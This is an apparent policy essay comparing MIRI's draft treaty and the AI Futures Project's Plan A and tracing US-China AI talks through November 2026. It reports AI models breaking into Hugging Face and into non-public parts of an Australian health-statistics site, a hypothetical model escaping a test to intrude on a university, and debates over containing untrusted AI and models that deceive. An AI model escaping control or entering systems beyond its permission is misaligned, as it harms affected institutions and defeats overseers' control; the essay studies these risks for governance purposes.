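Suppose a middle-sized country fills an unmarked building with chips equivalent to 20,000 H100s. Under the MIRI draft, the intelligence services of the United States, China or another member would probably find it. Scher and colleagues think they can locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s by their buildings and electricity use. Factory records might also show that chips were missing, or an engineer might report the site in exchange for asylum. The technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing.

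Any member of the coalition could ask another for an explanation. The country questioned would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. The Council could then order an inspection, and the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve the inspection, so either could block it to protect itself or a friendly country. A country that had never joined the coalition would have no legal duty to let inspectors in.

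This procedure is slow compared with the hardware. MIRI's figures for 16 chips imply that 20,000 chips would pass the upper training threshold in about 14 hours. Somebody would therefore have to notice the building that houses them during its construction, which takes months.

Under the draft, neither the United States nor China can veto the other's use of force. Suppose a country has a building full of chips and says it only wants to run existing models for its hospitals. Unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, but the chips do not prove that any training is planned. The United States could still decide that it had credible evidence and bomb the site. The Council would then review the strike, but it decides by consensus, so the United States could apparently block a finding against itself.

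Under Plan A, the same country would have more trouble obtaining the chips, since auditors in the factories would track them to licensed buyers. Discovery of the secret site would probably cause less alarm. In the scenario, the world's computing power equals about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and the site would hold 0.01% of that. The project calculates that even someone who hid 1.5% of the world's chips would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Published research would help the secret site, but the site would still be very short of chips.

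Plan A does not define who has the right to decide what happens to a third state. The American and Chinese leaders would bargain over it, and other governments would have as much influence as their power allowed. The third state would probably lose chip deliveries, access to foreign models and its share of the wealth. Plan A's threat to destroy computers is meant to make the United States and China keep their commitments to each other, so it gives a third state less specific warning of an attack than MIRI's draft does. Plan A also lacks the draft's written limits on such an attack.

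### Objections to MIRI's halt

Alexander argues for Plan A and against a halt lasting decades. He notes that arms control agreements between rivals tend to break down, citing New START and the nuclear deal with Iran. During a long halt, a secret project would continue, and it would become easier to hide as computing got cheaper. He also thinks delay has a downside, because advanced AI could help prevent other disasters such as pandemics and nuclear war.

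Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty might not last. They argue that a five-year pause might reduce the danger considerably but might also be too short, and that leaders who have prepared for a long halt can always end it early. This is reasonable if the treaty holds, but it does not help much if the treaty collapses after ten years with alignment still unsolved.

The two groups disagree most over whether AI can do the alignment research. Plan A depends on AI doing this work, which Scher and colleagues call an irresponsible gamble because early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and people may not be able to trust or control them. Alexander replies, in effect, that guards and isolation can make useful work possible even with systems that nobody fully trusts. Neither side can settle this yet, because nobody has ever contained large numbers of systems at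 the level of the best human experts over a period of years.

Another objection is that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but think the alternative is worse, because a private company that built and controlled superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow powers and transparency as safeguards, but the draft includes no court or elected body that could overrule the Council.

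The draft is also partly out of date. It focuses on training because in August 2025 running existing models did not seem dangerous enough to require the same control. Scher and colleagues warned that this could change and that monitoring how people use models would be more intrusive. Now that models such as Mythos exist, a treaty would probably also have to restrict the use of at least some models.

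### Objections to Plan A

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has detailed rules for destroying computers but almost none for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The essay argues that an agreement should leave less to raw power, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are supposed to do, and that neither government would give the other so much power over its economy without knowing the rules.

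Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose. He thinks open research and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle cases one by one, and he offered to adopt a better system if anyone proposed one. MIRI's veto rule is more definite, but it only settles that existing limits stay in force when the two powers disagree. In Plan A's example, the new method stays legal until they agree to ban it. MIRI's default is safer for a plan meant to prevent dangerous surprises.

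The essay also argues that China probably would not feel weak enough to accept such an intrusive deal, given its lead in batteries, robots and much other manufacturing. Kokotajlo conceded that the argument for Chinese interest would be weaker if China caught up. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind usually does.

Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give either country a reason to stay in the deal as technology and leaders change. The project relies on deterrence to keep them in, because a country that leaves would lose the computers it hoped to race with. This deterrence depends on each side believing that the other would destroy both countries' AI industries. Friedman points out that missile launches are visible on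 radar, whereas experts might disagree for weeks about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if Plan A collapsed, the world could be worse off than with no deal. Plan A adds enormous numbers of chips while holding back better methods. If the rules broke down, companies could turn all those chips to AI research at once, and superintelligence might arrive much sooner than without a deal. Forethought acknowledges that the threat of compute destruction is meant to prevent this. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project accepts that a version with fewer chips would address the concern and might be easier to enforce.

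Monitoring nearly all AI computing would also threaten privacy, because it would give governments physical access to almost everything people do with AI. The scenario's guarantee that operators will keep no user data covers only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, a tiny part of the total. The scenario also bans more advanced open-weight models, the obvious way to use AI privately. Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, but he was willing to give up the open-weight ban and protect far more private use. A reader later warned in the essay's comment thread that without the ban, terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics. Kokotajlo replied that this would probably happen eventually, but that better defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

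A more basic doubt in the same discussion is that the governments carrying out any power-sharing plan could choose an otherwise identical version that gives them more power. Kokotajlo admits that advanced AI concentrates power by default, but considers a consortium of several governments, some of them democratic, much less dangerous than one dictator. He does not explain why China would let democracies outvote it.

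### Stricter and milder variants

Some readers think Plan A is too permissive. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one argued for keeping research secret instead of open and penalising researchers who spread new methods, because a published breakthrough could make large data centres unnecessary. Kokotajlo objected that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. But he considers "Plan S", a much longer shutdown closer to MIRI's treaty, a serious option that might be better than Plan A. Another contributor would rather restrict the chip supply heavily and let research continue, which he thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

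The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands promotes, would require less. Developers who train models with more than a certain amount of computation would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause a project if the risk was unacceptable. Development could otherwise continue, and the treaty does not reserve the decisions for a council of the United States and China.

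MIRI also describes how governments could build up to the treaty it proposes in stages. The United States and China would start by issuing a joint declaration and promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. None of these early steps would bind a third country, and either government could stop after any of them.

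## Do the two countries fear the same things from AI?

Both governments fear that criminals and terrorists will misuse advanced AI, and they agree on this more than on any other AI danger. American and Chinese leaders have also begun to talk about keeping AI under human control. But neither government has made a serious sacrifice to prevent a loss of control, and each still worries about falling behind the other.

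### How a shared threat can make rivals cooperate

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists several reasons why rivals have worked together on sensitive technology. Some dangers cross borders, so neither country can deal with them alone. The leading country may also gain by making its rival's technology safer. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States shared the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

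The same reasoning could apply to AI, since a failure in one country can easily hurt the other. But it is harder to find remedies that do not also help a rival build stronger systems. For instance, developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which makes the models both safer and more capable.

### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

An attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, whatever country it comes from. If American companies restricted access to their most dangerous models while Chinese companies published similar ones, terrorists would use the Chinese models, and vice versa. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs essay by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, argues that controls in one country would then be useless.

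Biological weapons are probably the clearest example of a shared fear, because an engineered disease could spread to both countries wherever an attacker released it. Xiao Qian of CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua University, warns that AI could give small groups or even individuals abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. Her essay is in a CISS collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a set of expert comments, suggests that the two governments could begin by screening synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order would check whether a customer had asked for part of a dangerous organism.

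The United States and China are both vulnerable to cyberattacks because they use much of the same software. When an AI model finds a flaw in a widely used program, hospitals in Shanghai and Chicago are exposed until someone repairs the flaw.

Officials started paying much more attention to this danger in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and said it could not safely release the model to the public. Geopolitechs reports that Mythos could find software flaws and quickly turn them into working attacks. Most of the flaws it had found had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic gave access only to its own researchers and selected outsiders.

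Until then the Trump administration had shown little interest in discussing AI safety with China. On 24 April a US Treasury official said that the coming summit in Beijing would cover AI safety and threats from non-state actors. In an interview during the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out how to keep such models away from non-state actors. The administration then issued an executive order creating a voluntary 30-day government review of new models before release.

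The timing suggests that Mythos was the main cause of this change. Geopolitechs adds that the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models gave Washington another reason to talk, since rules for American companies alone soon wouldn't be enough.

Mythos worried Beijing for a somewhat different reason: the United States had it and China did not. According to ChinaFile, Chinese officials asked for access to the model and were refused. Chinese security companies then redoubled their efforts to build comparable tools, including tools for attack. But Chinese experts also saw a shared problem. In May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent research institute in Beijing, cited Mythos as an example of why managing AI had become a global issue, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

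### Accidents that cross borders

An AI system that escaped its operators could spread over the internet to computers in other countries. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models was a small example. It also showed that one country's technology can help with the other's accident, since Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the intrusion.

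A government might also mistake an accident for an attack. Xiao gives the example of an AI system that issues a false warning or carries out a cyber operation that nobody ordered. The other country could easily think this was deliberate, especially if it had little time to investigate, and might retaliate. Fairly ordinary AI could cause this, so officials who doubt predictions about superintelligence can still take the risk seriously.

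In April 2026 Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, three American specialists, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control over AI with Chinese researchers, officials and company representatives. They write in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that they argued that neither country could manage the risk alone and that working together on it would not be a concession. They also presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs that people are losing control of a system. They concluded there was a basis for structured talks but report no specific Chinese commitment.

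The evidence for loss of control as a shared threat is still weaker than the evidence for misuse. Criminals already want to attack computer networks, and better models help them do it. Nobody has yet seen an escaped AI system cause a disaster, and experts disagree about how likely that is.

### Chinese statements and Chinese rules

*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, is the most authoritative Chinese statement on these dangers. Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. He said that governments must keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control". He also opposed stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, a common Chinese complaint about American chip controls.

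Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, says this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control in AI specifically. But Arcesati is not sure he meant the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. In Chinese policy, "control" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The Foreign Ministry kept Xi's remark about human control in its official summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), but left out the sentence on loss of control.

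Chinese officials had made similar remarks for years. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's UN ambassador, who told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button". It also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said in 2025 that reckless competition over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI collected these statements to show that China would be open to an agreement, so they are not a balanced sample.

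In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a stronger warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on the subject from such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

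China has more extensive binding rules on AI than the United States, but most address other problems. Companies must register many models with the government and test them. Sheehan explains that regulators built this system mainly to control information online. They have since used it to require labels on AI-generated content and set strict rules for companion chatbots. They are now developing safeguards for AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf.

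*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and experts. It finds moderate agreement on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or write malware. The Chinese documents paid some attention to AI that evades human control, but the American ones discussed it much more.

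Chinese regulators had apparently not settled how to treat these dangers. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a draft AI safety standard, then removed the reference from a later draft. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, tested what models would say about hazardous chemicals, but it put the topic in the same category of forbidden content as gambling and pornography. That kind of test can show whether a model refuses to answer, but not how much its answer would help someone make a weapon. Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, so Chinese practice may have improved since.

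Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. Bucknall and colleagues cite safety commitments that CAICT published in 2024, which 17 companies were the first to sign. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, also joined the international pledges that AI developers made in Seoul that year. But jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Many safety researchers fear this because people might no longer understand or direct how the model improves.

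Chinese scientists are less ambiguous. MIRI quotes Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist who helps run China's AI safety institute, as warning that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Wasil and Durgin found in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) that experts in both countries had publicly expressed concern about AI escaping human control. These experts may influence their governments, but they cannot make commitments for them.

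Beijing's concern also depends partly on how well Chinese companies are doing. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that the balance between growth and control has shifted with China's view of its technological and economic position. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says in DigiChina's forum that officials thought the safety of the most capable models was a distant problem when Chinese models lagged, and became more interested as Chinese models approached the frontier. If Lu is right, the recent fear that Chinese models are falling behind again could weaken Beijing's interest in safety.

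### American statements and American rules

American leaders have been even less consistent. Siddiqui and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance as saying in 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. In September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Two months later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

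The United States has few federal rules on frontier AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected those models from theft, but Trump revoked it. Siddiqui and colleagues relied heavily on that order as evidence of American concern, so their study probably overstates how closely the two governments' official positions agree today. Trump introduced a voluntary review of new models after Mythos, though his administration has also used export controls to shut off a model.

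Some American states have gone further than the federal government. California's law SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Existing consumer protection law also applies to AI. Still, some Chinese participants in unofficial talks ask why the United States should lead the discussion of AI safety when it has no basic federal law on AI, according to Geopolitechs.

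American companies and researchers have done much more work on catastrophic risks than their Chinese counterparts. When Siddiqui and colleagues compared the two countries, American developers were already testing for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese institutions had only started to do so. But China has a regulatory system for AI that the United States lacks. The two countries could therefore learn from each other, as Sheehan recommends, without adopting the same laws.

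### What experts think the two could work on

The longest-running expert talks are the Track 2 dialogue between Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution, which Fu Ying and John Allen helped to start. The two institutions held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026. They also produced three reports on AI terminology, because participants often meant different things by the same words. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese participants in similar talks associated "AI safety" with content rules, copyright and American chip restrictions, while the Americans associated it with catastrophic misuse and AI that deceives people.

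The participants have still found common ground. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation between two American experts, identifies cyber and biological risks as shared concerns. In the CISS collection, Sun Chenghao proposes that the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers" and develop a common way to classify and assess risks. He adds that this would not be a G2.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent scientists from China and Western countries. Siddiqui and colleagues report that scientists at one meeting, in Beijing, agreed on a list of "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval and deceiving regulators. The scientists could agree partly because their list did not bind any government or company.

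Bucknall and colleagues examined how the two countries could do safety research together without giving away too much. They considered whether a project would make AI more capable in general, strengthen the rival in particular, reveal secrets or give the rival a chance to do damage.

| Area | What the two could do | Main risk | How suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Develop ways to prove claims about AI, such as how much compute a training run used | One side learns about the other's hardware or builds in a hidden weakness | More suitable |
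| Protocols | Agree on what counts as an AI incident and how to report it, or on standards for protecting models from theft | One side shapes the standards to favour its own companies | More suitable |
| Infrastructure | Share research software or computers | The same tools help to build stronger models | Less suitable |
| Evaluations | Develop tests of what models can do | Methods that reveal a model's full ability can also help to improve it | Less suitable |

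In these judgements, Bucknall and colleagues considered only the risks of cooperation, not how much each project would improve safety. Protocols look safe partly because they record what both sides already know, which may also limit how much they add.

Sheehan is more willing to share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, which he thinks could be among the most valuable results of talks. He says, for example, that the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, though nobody can measure these effects so precisely in practice. The two countries could still share general testing methods while withholding the techniques that draw out a model's most dangerous abilities.

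Chinese experts have their own reasons to prefer limited exchanges. Some fear that joint testing would help American intelligence agencies study Chinese companies, Geopolitechs reports. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) gives them some grounds for suspicion, since former American officials told Chow that safety talks offer useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but only if they are reciprocal. She says China would not accept assessment rules that the United States wrote alone.

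### Do they fear each other more?

Sceptics can reply that each government fears losing to the other more than it fears AI. The September 2026 argument over a slowdown supports them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He thought the United States could safely do this only while it was ahead of China, so he also wanted tighter chip controls to protect the American lead. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

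The proposal for a slowdown led each government to talk mainly about the other. The Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering". Trump said he wanted to keep leading China in AI. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Chinese state media article, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its advantage under a moratorium. Chinese experts told Qi that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China.

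Chinese experts reacted differently from their government, though. Zhuang and Sheehan (2026) point out in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that the government mostly attacked what Amodei had said about China, while Chinese technology and policy experts tended to doubt his motives or the plan's feasibility without rejecting the idea outright. In private conversations, some influential experts showed interest in slowing AI as one response to growing risks.

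One reply to the sceptics is that winning the race would not protect the winner. Chinese experts make this argument in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, another state media article. The argument holds for a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control, but it will not persuade a government that expects to manage those dangers better if it is ahead.

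Sheehan's argument is more convincing because it does not require either government to stop competing. He expects each to make its own AI safer out of self-interest, and to share what it learns when doing so makes the other less likely to cause a disaster. A government can fear its rival more than it fears AI and still want the rival's laboratories to prevent accidents. The sceptics are right about measures that would make a country lose its position in the race, most obviously a joint slowdown.

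### What needs only a protocol, and what needs joint limits

The two governments could reduce some kinds of misuse with a narrow protocol. They could both require companies to screen DNA orders, warn each other about serious software flaws and cooperate against criminals who use AI for fraud. Xiao also suggests that they name critical infrastructure that should be off limits and draw up a voluntary list of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. These measures would not slow AI development in either country.

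A protocol could also make one government less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack. Xiao proposes starting with emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before the September summit. Officials who receive a call would still have to decide whether to believe it, but they wouldn't have to rely only on their own suspicions.

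Keeping models as dangerous as Mythos away from criminals is harder. Once a company publishes such a model, better security for American models makes little difference, so both governments would have to restrict what their companies release. China would give up more, because many of its leading models are open-weight and its companies use them to win customers abroad. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says in DigiChina's forum that Xi is not ready to give up open-source AI, though she expects stricter rules on what companies can release.

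Preventing a loss of control over AI could require the most demanding limits. Sharing tests and incident reports would help if developers can make stronger models safe as they develop them. If they cannot, both countries would have to stop before building those models, because if only one stopped, the other would soon catch up. In September, Trump and the Chinese Foreign Ministry both dismissed calls for a slowdown. Neither government had by then proposed a joint limit on how capable AI may become.

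## What have the two governments agreed on AI so far?

Since November 2023, the American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They have not published a signed agreement on any of this. The record is mostly readouts, the separate summaries each government writes after a meeting, which often differ.

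### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, a few weeks after Kissinger and Allison had urged them to discuss AI when they met. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on the subject. According to the American readout, the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and make it safer. The Chinese readout listed an AI dialogue among several new areas of cooperation and gave less detail about its purpose.

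The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on how the two bureaucracies handle AI, a technology official from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese said they had protested American restrictions on their AI industry, and they wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement.

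The Geneva round was also the last. Asia Society reports that the channel did not continue after the US presidency changed hands, and attributes this mainly to its being staffed by generalists from diplomacy and the National Security Council. Knight and Singer, however, remember the American team as technical specialists. In either case, neither delegation came from an agency with authority over frontier models, because neither government had one.

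Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments' readouts included this statement, which makes it the firmest item in the record. The nuclear commitment covers only the decision to launch, so an AI system could still supply the warning or intelligence on which a president decides. The two presidents also did not define human control or arrange a way to verify it.

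### Beijing, May 2026

The official record then has an 18-month gap. President Trump and Xi discussed AI during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced that they had agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments. Asia Society notes that Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington issued no matching statement. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, reported the same difference, although Trump did talk about the AI discussion in a Fox News interview.

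The White House's list of the summit's results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (17 May 2026), did not mention the AI dialogue. The omission may have had a bureaucratic cause as well as a political one, since the AI talks had no institution of their own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken charge of AI because it came up in the trade negotiations he was leading. But the summit's main new institution was a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets that phrase as a sign that the two governments meant to keep AI and advanced chips off the board's agenda.

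### Washington, September 2026

The next talks took place in New York on 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi met at the White House. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, to negotiate on trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports in one sentence that they also discussed AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent worked on the incident channel that weekend.

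On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi told him the same day that the two countries should continue their dialogue and jointly guard against the misuse of AI, a modest request that still went further than Trump's position.

The White House published its results late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government followed on 26 September with a list of eight points, which the State Council and the Foreign Ministry both published. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI. They match almost sentence for sentence, so officials had evidently negotiated the wording.

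| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on establishing it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |

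The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list does not use the term. The difference is probably only in name, but it could cause trouble in the incident channel if an American official took "SI incident" to mean only a failure of the most advanced systems while the Chinese expected to hear about all AI incidents.

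Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they must have counted an earlier one, most likely the conversation in New York. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, then went a little further than the eight agreed points, which include only an exchange of views and the channel. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

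Separately from the AI items, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also mentions that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthrough in any of this. But it quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, who saw an effort to make the calmer relationship less dependent on the two leaders personally.

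### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the talks, and that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. He wanted to avoid "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but warned against illusions about their differences. The Chinese list from September had mentioned neither testing nor human judgment, so Beijing had not publicly accepted this American agenda.

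Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). They also had to discuss farm exports, Iran and Taiwan, so they cannot have discussed AI in much depth. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant. On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation that tried to suppress the technology (both remarks are in BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

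Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This was Xi's statement to Trump, not an agreed position. The only new agreement Xinhua reports is the action plan for strategic stability.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements. If that is accurate, the agreement extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to all armed force. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing its scope in two ways, first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions".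 The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might only require a person to approve the operation in which the drone flies.

Beijing's account of the meeting does not confirm the agreement or mention military decisions, and the report of Bessent's interview includes no Chinese response. Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent said, but it is not a commitment about weapons. Both governments put the same sentence in writing at Lima, but they have not done so for the wider promise, for which the only source is one American official.

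There is also no clear evidence that the dialogue's November exchange took place. Two days before the presidents met, the governments had not announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. The governments could count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, but that would be a poor substitute for officials comparing test methods.

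### How the incident channel would work

Bessent has described the channel as a direct way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. Suppose an American company's model escapes from a test and starts breaking into computers at a Chinese university. The company notices and tells the US government, although few federal rules would require it to. American officials decide the incident is serious enough to report, and they contact whoever is on duty in Beijing. The Chinese officials have to judge whether the message is true. If they believe it, they can block the model's connections and advise their leaders not to treat the intrusion as an attack.

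Neither government has explained publicly who would staff the channel. Asia Society argues that both will find this hard to decide, because the people who understand the models and the people with authority work in different places. In the United States, CAISI knows most about testing frontier models, but it is not a regulator, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. The Treasury has the president's confidence but only a small staff and little experience with AI. The National Security Agency has technical skill and influence, but Chinese officials would be unlikely to want to deal with a spy agency. China divides the subject among internet regulators, the industry ministry, diplomats, security services and the army, and has not clearly put anyone in charge of judging the risks of frontier models.

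The threshold for an alert is just as uncertain. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government site for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Some officials would call that a serious incident because a model broke into a government system, and others a minor fault with no victims. It is also unclear whether either government would have to report an open-weight model that criminals had downloaded. Bessent's wording covers each country's own models, but a Chinese company cannot see what someone in a third country does with a copy of its model.

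The two governments also haven't settled what should follow an alert. The government receiving it might expect technical records, a promise to shut the model down, or compensation. The government sending it might be tempted to wait, for fear of revealing a weakness in its systems. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

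### Lessons from the hotline and the navies

American officials and journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, some messages between the leaders had taken many hours to arrive. The hotline memorandum specified the cables and teleprinters, and each government promised to keep its end working at all times and to deliver messages promptly to its own leader. The two governments did not need to define an emergency, because the leaders could decide for themselves what counted as one. But an AI alert would probably begin with technical staff, who need to know in advance what they must report.

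The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement went further by also changing how the U.S. and Soviet navies behaved. Captains had to keep clear of the other side's formations and could not aim guns at its ships in mock attacks. Naval attachés exchanged information about collisions, and officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong. An equivalent for AI might put hospitals and power grids off limits to automated cyber operations, as Xiao and others have proposed. The United States and China have announced no such rule.

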